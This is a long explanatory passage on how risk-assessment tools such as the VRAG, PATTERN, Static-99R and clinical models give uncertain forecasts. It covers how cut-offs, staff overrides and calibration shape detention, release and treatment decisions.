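Averaging many refitted models, as in a random forest, makes the forecasts more stable, but it also makes the calculation hard for an officer or doctor to follow. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes using bootstrap samples to train a single, more stable model that people can still interpret. Riley and colleagues caution that such methods reduce instability without removing it, and that sample size ultimately limits them all.

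### What an interval around a forecast describes

In 2007 the critics tried to calculate a margin of error for one person's forecast and got ranges that covered almost every probability. Some medical tools print an interval beside each forecast. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe an imaginary 54-year-old with a head injury. A tool called CRASH estimates this person's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%.

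This interval is far narrower than the critics' because it is a range for the average risk of people with the same recorded characteristics, like the intervals in Hart and Cooke's study of 90 sex offenders. This patient's own risk could therefore lie outside the range of 48% to 69%.

The simulation by Riley and Collins could compare forecasts with one person's true risk because the researchers had set that risk themselves, giving the same one to everybody with the same value of the predictor. Nobody can look up Daniel's true risk in this way.

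Researchers disagree about whether doctors should show patients such intervals. Riley and colleagues argue that developers should always calculate them. A doctor who saw an interval from 8% to 89% would have reason not to rely on the model for that patient, and regulators could spot models built on too little data. Intervals can also show whether a model serves some groups less well than others. In one study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, the forecasts for Black patients were more uncertain than those for other groups, which the forecasts alone would not have shown.

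Patients the researchers consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own forecasts were. One member of a group for people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable the figure could have been. This person thought that knowing the interval around it might have led to different treatment.

Opponents point out that "30 out of 100 people like you will die" already expresses uncertainty, and many patients find even that hard to understand. Adding an interval may confuse or frighten them, or reduce their trust in the doctor. Riley and colleagues accept much of this. They would let the doctor decide whether a particular patient will benefit from seeing the interval, and they want more research on how to present it.

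The interval matters less for the decision if Mossman and Sellke are right that a board should act on its best estimate. But Riley and colleagues show that uncertainty can change the best estimate. They describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, so he should have the biopsy, but the average of his bootstrap probabilities is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. Because his risk is so close to the threshold, though, the wrong choice would make him only slightly worse off on average.

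A more practical use is to decide when to look for more information. If 40% of a person's refitted probabilities fall on the other side of the cut-off, a doctor can order another test. A parole board could ask for a second tool or a fuller assessment, as long as it does so for people on both sides of the cut-off.

### What larger samples can't settle

A larger sample narrows the spread from refitting, but developers still have to choose which predictors to include. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, tested the effect of that choice with the records of nearly 3.9 million patients in England. Doctors there used the QRISK2 tool to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, and guidelines recommended considering statins from 10%. The researchers built a model with the same predictors as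 QRISK2 and then added more in stages. The table covers women to whom the first model gave a risk of 9% to 10%.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Middle 95% of these women's risks |
|---|---|---|
| B | Added the extra predictors in QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0–13.5% |
| C | Added alcohol abuse, anxiety, an enlarged heart chamber, and numbers of medical records and prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% |
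| D | Added the calendar year | 4.9–15.0% |
| E | Added the region of England | 4.6–15.5% |
| F | Kept model E but filled in missing measurements differently | 4.4–16.3% |

Under the first model, the ordinary 95% interval for these women averaged only 9.1% to 9.9%. Sampling error was very small because there were millions of records, but the choice of predictors could still halve a woman's forecast or raise it by more than half. The usual measure of discrimination barely changed, rising from .86 to .87.

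Some of this spread is to be expected when a model divides a group more finely. In the invented population, adding the violent record to Tool A would split the drinkers' 40% into 30% and 50% without showing that 40% had been wrong for drinkers as a whole. The calendar year is different because heart disease was becoming less common by about 4% a year, which halves the rate between 1998 and 2015. A model that ignores the year effectively compares today's patients with an average of patients from the whole period. Pate and colleagues estimated that 6.7 million people in England would have been at or above 10% under the first model in 2016, and that 3.8 million of them would have fallen below 10% under model F, mainly because of this trend. In this case the two reference groups aren't equally legitimate, and following recent patients would show which forecast was closer.

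Other differences would remain however many records were added. The database had no usable information on diet or exercise, so Pate and colleagues suspect that the real uncertainty is larger than they could measure. Another four million records with the same gaps wouldn't help a doctor tell a woman who runs every morning from one who never exercises, so the doctor would still have to ask them about it.

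## How the choice of cut-off changes the errors

People who agree on Daniel's forecast can still disagree about whether to release him. A parole board that uses the VRAG has to choose which bands of people to detain, and that choice determines which mistakes it makes. The table applies three possible cut-offs to the 618 Ontario men, as if a board could have kept them in detention.

| Detain from | Men detained | Of these, violent again | Not violent again | Share of the 192 violent men detained | Share of the 426 others detained | Violent men released |
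|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 5 | 324 | 155 (48%) | 169 | 81% | 40% | 37 |
| Band 7 | 112 | 72 (64%) | 40 | 38% | 9% | 120 |
| Band 8 | 38 | 31 (82%) | 7 | 16% | 2% | 161 |

The forecasts and the AUC are the same in every row. Daniel's risk is 35% whichever cut-off the board chooses, but the board would detain him only under the lowest one. Lowering the cut-off from band 8 to band 5 means detaining 124 more men who would have been violent and 162 more who would not.

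A cut-off's sensitivity is the share of violent men it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other men it does not flag. The VRAG has a sensitivity of 81% at one cut-off and a specificity of 98% at another, but no single cut-off gives both. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that a model has no sensitivity until someone picks a threshold.

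Neller and Frederick (2013), in *Classification Accuracy of Actuarial Risk Assessment Instruments*, found that the manuals for forensic tools often omit these figures. They propose a graph that shows, for each cut-off, what share of the flagged people would reoffend at every possible base rate. On the VRAG, 64% of the men in band 7 and above were violent again in a sample with a base rate of 31%. With a base rate of 10% and the same sensitivity and specificity, only 31% of the men in those bands would be violent again.

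### Working out a threshold from costs

Let C be the cost of acting on someone who would not have reoffended, and B the benefit of acting on someone who would have. If a person's risk is p, acting brings an average benefit of pB and an average cost of (1 − p)C. It is worth acting when pB is at least (1 − p)C, which means when:

p ≥ C ÷ (C + B)

The threshold is 25% if B is three times C, and 50% if they are equal. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of B to C that a given threshold implies. The judges in Monahan and Silver's survey would commit someone at a 26% risk of violence, so they were in effect treating one justified commitment as worth about 2.8 needless ones.

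B is the difference that acting makes, which can be much smaller than the harm of the offence. Suppose an agency rates a violent offence at 100 units of harm and a period of detention at 25, whoever serves it. If detention always prevents the offence, B is 75 and C is 25, so the threshold is 25%. Suppose the agency also rates a treatment programme at 2 units, and the programme prevents one offence in five. B is then 20 − 2, or 18, and C is 2, so the threshold is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. The agency should use different cut-offs for the two decisions even though it rates the offence the same in both.

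Wynants and colleagues consider a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the risk of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if they treat it, and 5% if they operate on a harmless tumour. The benefit of treating a cancer (B) is therefore 80 percentage points, the harm of an unnecessary operation (C) is 5, and the threshold is 5 ÷ 85, or about 6%. The cut-off that produced the fewest errors in their data was 31%.

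Of 1,000 women like those in the study, about 410 would have cancer. With a cut-off of 31%, doctors would miss about 49 cancers and operate needlessly on about 90 women. With a cut-off of 6%, they would miss about 8 and operate needlessly on about 230. The lower cut-off leads to about 100 more errors, but by these estimates of harm, its errors would cause about 18 deaths or severe illnesses instead of 44.

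The formula assumes calibrated forecasts. Minimizing the number of errors treats both kinds as equally bad, so with calibrated forecasts the best cut-off would have been 50%. It was 31% because about 60% of the women with forecasts between 31% and 50% had cancer. An agency that applies a carefully reasoned threshold to forecasts that are too low will act too rarely.

### Comparing cut-offs by net benefit

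Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. If n is the number of people assessed and t is the action threshold, then:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The last fraction equals C ÷ B, so it converts needless actions into the same units as justified ones. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy subtracts a quarter of a point.

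A board with a threshold of 25% that detains everyone in band 5 and above has a net benefit of 155 ÷ 618 − (169 ÷ 618) × ⅓, or 0.16. That is as good as detaining 16 men in every 100, all 16 of whom would have been violent. The table gives the figures per 100 men for boards with different thresholds.

| Policy | Threshold 25% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone | 8.1 | −37.9 | −175.7 |
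| Detain from band 5 | 16.0 | −2.3 | −57.0 |
| Detain from band 7 | 9.5 | 5.2 | −7.8 |
| Detain from band 8 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Detain no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each threshold has a different best policy, and a tool can do harm if its cut-off doesn't suit the people using it. A board with a threshold of 50% would do better to release everybody than to detain everyone in band 5 and above, even though the VRAG's forecasts are equally good in both cases.

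### Cut-offs chosen by a statistic

Researchers often use the data to choose the cut-off. A popular method is to maximize Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the VRAG table the index is .41 at band 5, .37 at band 6 and .28 at band 7, so Daniel would be detained under this method.

Adding a band to the detained group raises the index only if the band holds a larger share of the 192 violent men than of the 426 others, which happens only when the band's rate of violence is above the base rate of 31%. Maximizing the index is therefore the same as using an action threshold of 31%, which implicitly treats one justified detention as worth 2.2 needless ones. Smits (2010) gives the general proof in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*.

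The hidden ratio changes with the population's base rate. If the base rate were 10% and the VRAG ranked people equally well, the index would still put the cut-off at band 5, although only about 12% of the men in that band would be violent again. The implied value of one justified detention would rise from 2.2 needless detentions to nine, even though nobody's views on violence or liberty had changed. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

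Smits shows that the index treats the two errors as equally bad only when half the population has the condition. The index gives equal weight to the two error rates, but when the groups differ in size, one percentage point represents a different number of people in each. Many researchers believe that the index always treats the errors as equally bad, and *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, published in 2026, still describes it that way.

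Other reasonable-sounding rules lead to different cut-offs from the same table. Minimizing total errors on the VRAG puts the cut-off at band 7, with 160 errors. The Parkinson's study also discusses a cut-off that flags about as many people as have the condition, which is useful for estimating how common it is. On the VRAG that would be band 6, which flags 208 men, compared with the 192 who were violent.

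The answers also depend on chance. If five of the 41 men in band 7 who committed violence had not done so, a cut-off at band 8 would have produced the fewest errors. Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting a model's results at several thresholds and choosing one only after testing the model. If the exact harm of each kind of error is unknown, developers can ask users for the largest and smallest number of needless interventions they would accept to find one real case. Smits adds that a test still in development doesn't need a cut-off.

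### The line for US federal prisoners

The US Justice Department changed PATTERN's cut-offs in May 2022, when it replaced the version affected by coding errors. Its *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) gives the new ranges for general reoffending, defined as any re-arrest or return to federal prison within three years.

| Level | Men's scores | Share of men | Rate | Women's scores | Share of women | Rate |
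|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 5 | 10.5% | 8.7% | −27 to 7 | 30.0% | 8.5% |
| Low | 6 to 39 | 44.7% | 32.7% | 8 to 38 | 53.3% | 35.4% |
| Medium | 40 to 54 | 23.0% | 62.9% | 39 to 52 | 11.5% | 61.6% |
| High | 55 to 109 | 21.8% | 80.4% | 53 to 102 | 5.3% | 74.5% |

Under the old ranges, 44.0% of men and 78.3% of women would have been classed as minimum or low risk. The new ranges raised these shares to 55.2% and 83.2%. The department said it changed the ranges to let more prisoners earn and use time credits, to reduce racial disparities in who qualified, and to keep the levels consistent with public safety.

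The share of Black men at the two lower levels rose from 31.7% to 43.1%, and the share of white men from 55.7% to 65.2%. The gap between them therefore narrowed only from 24 percentage points to 22. (The department gives the new ratio of white to Black men as 1.42, but its own percentages give 1.51.)

On public safety, the department pointed out that men at the two lower levels would have an average reoffending rate of 28.1%. But most of those men already qualified. The decision concerned the 11% of men who moved from medium to low, and the department gave no separate rate for them. They have the highest scores in the new low band, so their rate is probably above that band's average of 32.7% and below the medium band's 62.9%. The average for everyone below a cut-off can be low even when the people just added have a much higher risk.

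The department left the cut-offs for violence unchanged, and a prisoner's final level is still the higher of the two results. On the men's violence scale, 9.2% of the low band and 20.2% of the medium band are re-arrested for violence, so the risk at the cut-off between them is probably between those rates. If we treat that cut-off as an action threshold, one justified refusal of early release counts as much as four to ten needless ones. For general reoffending, it counts as much as about 0.6 to two. The difference makes sense, because violence does more harm. The ratios are rough, since refusing the credits only delays release and can't prevent later offences.

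One point can change a person's risk level. Suppose a 40-year-old man has a criminal history score of 8, finished high school, has completed one programme, and gets no points on any other item. On the score sheet published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, his general score is 21 + 24 − 2 − 3, or 40, which is medium. One vocational course would take off a point and move him to low. Turning 41 would also move him to low, because it takes off seven points. At medium, he earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes and normally can't use them to leave early. At low, he can earn 15 days and use them, provided his violence score is also low enough.

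Gerchick and Buskey (2022), in *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, called the setting of cut-offs a policy choice and asked the department to widen the lower levels further. They noted that men under 26 can't reach the minimum level however many programmes they complete. The lowest general score such a man can get on the score sheet is 13, which is too high for that level. The Heritage Foundation (2020) had warned of the opposite danger, that officials would come under pressure to use PATTERN to shrink the prison population at the expense of public safety, and neither position depends on how well PATTERN ranks prisoners.

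### A score written into Virginia law

In 2006 Virginia's legislature required the prison system to score men convicted of certain sexual offences on the Static-99 before releasing them, and wrote the cut-off into the statute. A man who scored 5, or 4 if the victim was under 13, was sent for a full evaluation and could be committed indefinitely. The Static-99 replaced the four-item RRASOR, and the change raised the share of men sent for evaluation from about 7% to about 24%. One of them argued that the new test violated his right to due process, but Judge Sharrett refused to dismiss the case against him.

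The legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), reported in its *Review of the Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* (2012) that 76% of the 3,140 men scored by mid-2011 fell below the cut-off and had no chance of commitment. Courts found that 40% of the rest were sexually violent predators. According to JLARC, no other state specified a tool and score in its statute.

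JLARC described a prisoner who told a counsellor that he was still attracted to children and feared he couldn't control himself after release. He scored 3, so the state had to let him go without a full evaluation. One official estimated there might be three to five such cases a year. The state also had to evaluate men who scored high because of offences committed decades earlier but were now too ill to reoffend. JLARC based its case partly on the critics' interval of 4% to 92% for one man with a score of 5. Statisticians reject that interval, but the examples above don't depend on it.

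The meaning of a score of 5 had also changed. When Virginia adopted the tool, a 5 meant a 32% risk of sexual reoffending within five years. The developers later lowered the estimate to 17%. JLARC calculated that 224 of the 275 men referred after the updates would have fallen below a cut-off set at a risk comparable to the original 32%. Courts had already committed 30 of the 224. Because the law specified a score, the new estimates in effect nearly halved the risk threshold without a vote. If the law had specified a 32% risk instead, the required score would have risen with the new estimates.

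The Code of Virginia's *§ 37.2-903. Database of prisoners convicted of sexually violent offenses* (2015) kept the scores but let the prison director refer a lower-scoring man in aggravating circumstances and exclude men too incapacitated to be dangerous. The Virginia General Assembly's *Sexually violent predators; evidence-based assessment protocol* (2018) removed the scores. The current Code of Virginia requires only an evidence-based protocol approved by two officials. That protocol combines the Static-99R with aggravating and mitigating factors.

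Virginia's behavioural health department (DBHDS) believes the new protocol identifies high-risk men more accurately. Its *Sexually Violent Predator Screening Protocol Report 2019* (2019) reports that the share of screened men sent for full evaluation fell from 21% in 2013 to 7% in 2019. Over the same period, the share of evaluated men whom courts found to be sexually violent predators rose from 47% to an estimated 66%. The estimate in Virginia DBHDS (2026) is 76%, but 22 of the 23 findings behind it are projections.

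These figures don't show that the screening became more accurate. Moving the VRAG's cut-off from band 5 to band 8 also raises the share of flagged men who are violent, from 48% to 82%, without improving any individual forecast. The higher cut-off also misses more of the men who are violent. Virginia courts committed or conditionally released about 52 men a year as predators from 2013 to 2017 (about 10% of those screened), and an estimated 22 in 2019 (about 5%). To find out whether the protocol is better or only stricter, the state would have to follow the men it no longer evaluates and count their new offences.

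### People just either side of the line

Any cut-off treats some nearly identical people differently. In Virginia, 333 men scored 4 and went free without a full evaluation, while 285 scored 5 and faced one. JLARC found that a man's prospects depended more on which side of the cut-off he fell than on how high he scored.

Cut-offs are sometimes chosen for convenience. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that medical guidelines favour memorable round numbers, which puts patients between the round number and the best threshold at extra risk. Moving the cut-off to the best threshold would help those patients, but some people would still fall just above or below it.

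One remedy is a grey zone, a range of forecasts around the cut-off for which the board gathers more information before deciding. Suppose a board's threshold is 25%, because it counts a released man's violent offence as 3 units of harm and a needless detention as 1. For a man with a 25% forecast, releasing and detaining both have an expected harm of 0.75. Suppose also that a fuller assessment would show that half of such men have a 10% risk and half a 40% risk. The board could then release the lower-risk men, with an expected harm of 0.30 each, and detain the higher-risk men, with an expected harm of 0.60 each. The average would fall to 0.45, so the assessment is worthwhile if the board counts its burden as less than 0.30 units of harm per man. For a man with a 5% forecast, an assessment that could only move him to 2% or 8% would not affect the decision, because both are below the threshold.

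A grey zone has edges too, but being on the wrong side of one harms a man less, because it affects whether he gets another assessment rather than directly deciding whether he goes free. The cheaper and more informative the extra assessment is, the wider the zone should be.

Another remedy is to rescore people near the cut-off, both above and below it. In Virginia's prison system, a second employee rescored every man at or above the cut-off, but rescored men below it only if the file or the scoring was open to interpretation. If one in ten of the 333 men who scored 4 should have scored 5, about 33 should have gone forward, and the routine check would have missed most of them.

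What happens to the people above the cut-off also matters. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested a 2026 model that predicts deaths among patients in neurological intensive care. Nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived. The researchers therefore warned that doctors should not use the cut-off to limit or withdraw treatment. The same cut-off might be reasonable for deciding which patients a nurse checks more often.

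### When staff override the tool

JLARC wanted staff to treat the score as a guideline they could depart from. Many agencies already allow this. In the federal prison system, for example, a warden can make an exception for a prisoner who scores above PATTERN's cut-off. The best evidence on such overrides comes from federal probation, where officers use a 15-item tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to place people at one of four risk levels.

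Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 of these assessments. Officers had overridden 10.6% of them, and about 99% of the overrides raised the risk level. Officers moved nearly half of the low-risk people whose level they changed straight to the highest level. The table gives the share of the 27,480 people with overrides who were arrested again within two years.

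| Level | Arrested again, by the tool's level | Arrested again, by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (only 33 people) | 16.9% |
| AUC | .67 | .56 |

The tool had separated these people fairly well, and the officers' changes removed most of that separation. A policy allowed officers to move people with sexual offences to a higher level regardless of score, and the loss was greatest for this group. Officers put 93% of them at the highest level, and the AUC fell from .66 to .51, close to random ranking. The AUC fell less, from .67 to .63, for overrides based on an officer's own judgment.

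More than half of the reasons officers gave for those discretionary overrides concerned things the tool had already scored, such as drug use and criminal history, so they were counting the same facts twice. Some overrides were unrelated to risk, with officers raising the level because a condition such as electronic monitoring created more work.

Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests among the people whose level went up, which would make the overrides look worse than they were. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels, but it had to be the same because both sets contain the same people, so it doesn't rule out an effect of supervision. An earlier federal study offers better evidence. It found that people with overrides were arrested about as often as others at their original level, as we'd expect if the officers had added no useful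 information. That comparison could also hide an effect of supervision.

An officer may also override a forecast to watch a man more closely because a new sexual offence would be especially harmful, even if it is unlikely. An AUC for arrests can't test whether that reason is sound. In the threshold formula, the greater harm means a larger B and a lower threshold, but it doesn't mean that the man's risk is high. The agency could set a separate threshold for such cases and leave the forecast unchanged, so that later readers could still learn something about risk from the label "high risk".

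Overrides can worsen prediction even when most of them lower the risk level. In a Canadian study described by Cohen and colleagues, officers lowered the level of 144 people and raised that of 93, and prediction got worse for the people affected. Cohen and colleagues would still keep overrides but use them sparingly, because officers who couldn't depart from the tool might alter the item scores to get the level they wanted, or ignore the level in practice. Developers of such tools suggest limiting overrides to at most 10% of cases, and perhaps 2% or 3%.

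This evidence concerns routine overrides, so we can infer little from it about rare cases such as Peter's stroke or the Virginia prisoner who said he couldn't control himself. The facts in those cases are specific, strongly relevant and not covered by the instrument's items. An agency could allow an override only when a fact meets all three conditions, have a second person approve it, and compare the later outcomes of people whose level was overridden with those of others at the same original level.

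### What evidence can settle

A dispute about a cut-off is easier to resolve if the participants look at how lowering it by each band would change the errors. The table starts with a board that detains only people in bands 8 and 9 of the VRAG, then lowers the cut-off one band at a time.

| Band added | More violent men detained | More men needlessly detained | Needless detentions per violent man |
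|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | 33 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 42 | 54 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 41 | 75 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 19 | 92 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 89 | 7.4 |

A board willing to accept three needless detentions for each violent man detained should set its cut-off at band 5, while a board willing to accept only one should set it at band 7.

Some disagreements about these steps are factual. Suppose two members of a board would both accept three needless detentions for each violent man detained, but one thinks only 20% of local men in band 5 are violent again. Detaining that band would then mean four needless detentions for each violent man, so this member would leave it out. A follow-up of local men could show who is right. Researchers can also estimate how many offences detention prevents and how many it only postpones, what it does to the men and their families, and whether a cheaper measure would work nearly as well.

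If the two members agree on all of this, but one would accept three needless detentions and the other only one, more data won't resolve their disagreement, because it is about how much liberty to give up for safety. In a democracy, a legislature or a court should look at the table and make that choice before anyone knows which prisoners will fall on which side of the cut-off.

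## Whether a band's stated rate holds in other places, times and groups

The board member who thinks that only 20% of local men in band 5 are violent again could be right even if the VRAG ranks local men as well as it ranked the men in Ontario. Suppose the base rate of violence halves between the tool's development and its use, from 31% to 15.5%, but the distribution of scores stays the same both among men who are violent again and among men who are not. The odds of violence in every band then fall to 0.41 times their old value. In band 5 they fall from 0.55 (41 to 75) to 0.22, which is a rate of 18%.

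| VRAG band | Stated rate | Rate after the base rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 | 35% | 18% |
| 6 | 44% | 24% |
| 7 | 55% | 34% |
| 8 | 76% | 56% |

The AUC is still .76, because it depends only on how the violent men's scores compare with the other men's, so a researcher who checked only the AUC would not notice that the manual's rates no longer hold. A board that trusts the manual and detains at 50% would keep detaining the men in band 7, two-thirds of whom would not be violent again.

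### Comparing stated rates with outcomes

The simplest check is to add up everyone's stated probabilities to get the expected number of people with the outcome, then compare that with the observed number. For 618 new men from the population with the halved base rate, the manual's rates add up to about 173 violent men, but only 96 would be violent. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is 96 ÷ 173, or 0.56. A ratio below 1 means that the tool overstates risk on average.

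Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe two further measures, which come from one equation:

ln( actual odds ) = a + b × ln( stated odds )

To find the calibration intercept, the researcher fixes b at 1 and estimates a. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the tool overstates risk. In the VRAG example, the intercept is −0.90, the logarithm of 0.41. To find the calibration slope, the researcher estimates both a and b. The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1.

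A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme. Suppose a tool gives half its population 90% and the other half 10%, the slope is 0.5 and a is 0. The actual rates are then 75% and 25%. The O:E is 1 because the errors in the two halves cancel, but every forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* reports a similarly low slope, 0.46, from a test of its model on 140 new patients.

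Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had cancer, but the model's probabilities added up to only about 353, a ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) of 1.23. The slope of 0.93 shows that the spread of the probabilities was about right, but the intercept of 0.81 shows that the odds of cancer were roughly 2.2 times the stated odds. A woman with a stated risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 20%. Guidelines often recommend more extensive surgery from 10%, so surgeons who followed the model's figures would in effect have waited until the risk was about 20%.

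A calibration curve gives more detail by plotting the observed rate against the stated probability. The curve of a perfectly calibrated tool follows the diagonal. Since few people share exactly the same probability, researchers either sort people into five or ten groups or fit a smooth curve.

### Errors that cancel within a band

Grouping people into bands can hide errors in individual forecasts. Suppose a band contains 200 people, and the tool gives half of them 12% and the other half 28%, although everyone's risk is really 20%. The expected number of events is 12 + 28, or 40, and the observed number is 20 + 20, also 40, so a check of the whole band shows no error. But an agency with a threshold of 25% would act on the 100 people with the higher figure, who are no riskier than the others. A smooth curve of the observed rate against the stated probability would reveal the problem, because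 it would be flat.

Errors that cancel out among people with the same stated probability don't show up even on a smooth curve. If half of the people given 20% have a 10% risk and the other half have a 30% risk, the curve will lie exactly on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues say a model has "strong calibration" if it is right for every combination of its predictors, and they consider this practically unachievable. Researchers can partly check for it by drawing separate curves for subgroups, including groups defined by characteristics that the model doesn't use.

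Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, demonstrated the problem using simulated people whose true probabilities they knew. Their smallest decision tree sorted people into five groups, much like a tool with five bands. On 10,000 new cases, its stated probabilities differed from the smoothed observed rates by an average of one percentage point. A tree with 132 groups had an average difference of three points, but its probabilities matched the spread of the true ones far better. Choosing between the two on calibration alone would have favoured the five-group tree.

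Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommend that every study report the AUC, a smoothed calibration curve, net benefit or another measure of usefulness for decisions, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome. They call the once-popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test of calibration outdated. It can miss a real error in a small study and flag a trivial one in a very large study.

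### One Static-99R score, many rates

Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment*, combined 23 samples totalling 8,106 sex offenders. The Static-99R ranked people about equally well in all the samples, but the reoffending rate at each score varied widely. Helmus and Thornton (2015), in *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R*, reported that a score of 2 corresponded to a rate of 3% in some samples and 20% in others. They wrote that this variation had "thoroughly undermined" the idea that each score has a single rate.

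Some of the variation may come from the follow-up, because researchers counted new charges in several samples and only convictions in others. The men also differ in ways that the ten items don't capture. Courts and prisons had selected the men in some samples because they seemed unusually dangerous or in need of treatment, so these men probably had more psychological problems than others with the same scores. The developers responded by publishing separate rates for routine and preselected samples. The table gives the five-year rates from Helmus and colleagues' 2021 workbook.

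| Static-99R score | Routine samples | High-risk, high-need samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 48.4% |

For a man who scores 2, using the second column instead of the first raises the forecast by more than adding two points to his score would. For a man who scores 10, the choice of column makes no difference. The second column is also less certain because it is based on 860 men, compared with 7,244 for the first.

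The workbook tells evaluators to use the routine rates in most situations. An evaluator who wants the higher ones should first measure risk factors that the Static-99R leaves out. In one of its sample reports, a man scores 6 on a second instrument, the STABLE-2007, close to the routine average of 7, so the evaluator keeps the routine rates. In another, a man scores 30 on the changeable risk factors of the VRS-SO. The average in preselected groups is 27.2, so the evaluator uses the higher rates. Lee and Hanson, who produced the latest routine rates, advise against the high-risk ones without strong justification and would have evaluators consider local base rates where these exist, according to Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?*

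This advice is better than using one rate for everyone, but it creates another cut-off. Two men with a Static-99R score of 2 and nearly equal scores on the second instrument can get rates of 4.6% and 11.3%. An estimate that combines both instruments would avoid this jump, and the workbook mentions such estimates for the Static-99R with the STABLE-2007.

Rates also change with time. The routine rate for a score of 6 was 20.5% in the 2016 norms and is now 17.6%. Lee and Hanson think that revisions of this size will rarely change a decision, since risk factors outside the tool matter more. An individual's time since release can also matter more than such a revision. A man's Static-99R score stays the same while he lives in the community without a new sexual offence, but his risk falls, and the workbook lowers his risk level to reflect this. A new conviction for a non-sexual offence offsets about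 3.3 years of that time.

### Stated and observed rates in recent studies

Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, tested FoVOx, a tool for predicting violent reoffending after forensic psychiatric care, on 767 Swedish patients who left care between 2014 and 2023. The tool ranked these patients less well than the original ones, with AUCs of .69 at one year and .71 at two, down from .77. Its two-year probabilities were slightly too low (intercept 0.20, slope 0.95), so a patient given 20% would have had a risk of about 24%. At one year, the tool instead overstated the highest risks.

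The errors were larger when a medical model was applied in another country. OxSATS estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm and was developed from Swedish data. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16,130 people who had gone to a hospital in Oxford. The model still ranked them fairly well by risk, but its figures implied about 186 suicides and there were 106, including deaths of undetermined intent. Counting only confirmed suicides made the overstatement worse, with the ratio of observed to expected deaths falling as low as 0.41. The Oxford records had no information on psychiatric medication, one of the model's 11 predictors, so the researchers used the Swedish average for everyone.

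British government analysts have similarly checked the tools that prisons and probation use in England and Wales. In *Revalidation*, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) followed 81,258 people for two years after they started a community sentence or left prison on licence in 2018. The tools include OGRS3, which predicts any reoffending, and OSP/C, which predicts contact sexual offences by men with a sexual offending history.

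| Tool and population | Stated rate | Observed rate | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxSATS, Oxford hospital patients | 1.2% | 0.7% | .73 |
| OGRS3, everyone | 48.9% | 45.1% | .74 |
| OSP/C, all eligible men | 1.1% | 2.2% | .68 |
| OSP/C, very high band | 4.0% | 8.3% | – |

OSP/C understated the risk by about half. It also ranked people less accurately than in earlier research, where its C-index was .76. Craik and colleagues class OGRS3 as well calibrated, but their standard is lenient. A tool that predicts 50% when the true rate is 45% would also meet it, although that error could change a decision.

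OGRS3 was much less accurate for people already under supervision in June 2018, some of whom had gone many months without an offence. It overstated the risk by 14 points in the medium band, 17 in the high band and 13 in the very high band. The tool does not account for time without an offence, and two newer tools that do account for it had much smaller errors. An officer can therefore score someone correctly and still give a misleading forecast by using the tool at the wrong stage of the sentence.

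### Correcting the rates

Recalibration means estimating a and b from local outcomes and using the equation to correct each stated probability. For the VRAG with the halved base rate, the correction lowers everyone's log odds by 0.90, so Daniel's 35% becomes 18%. Nobody's rank changes, because a higher stated probability still gives a higher corrected one as long as b is positive.

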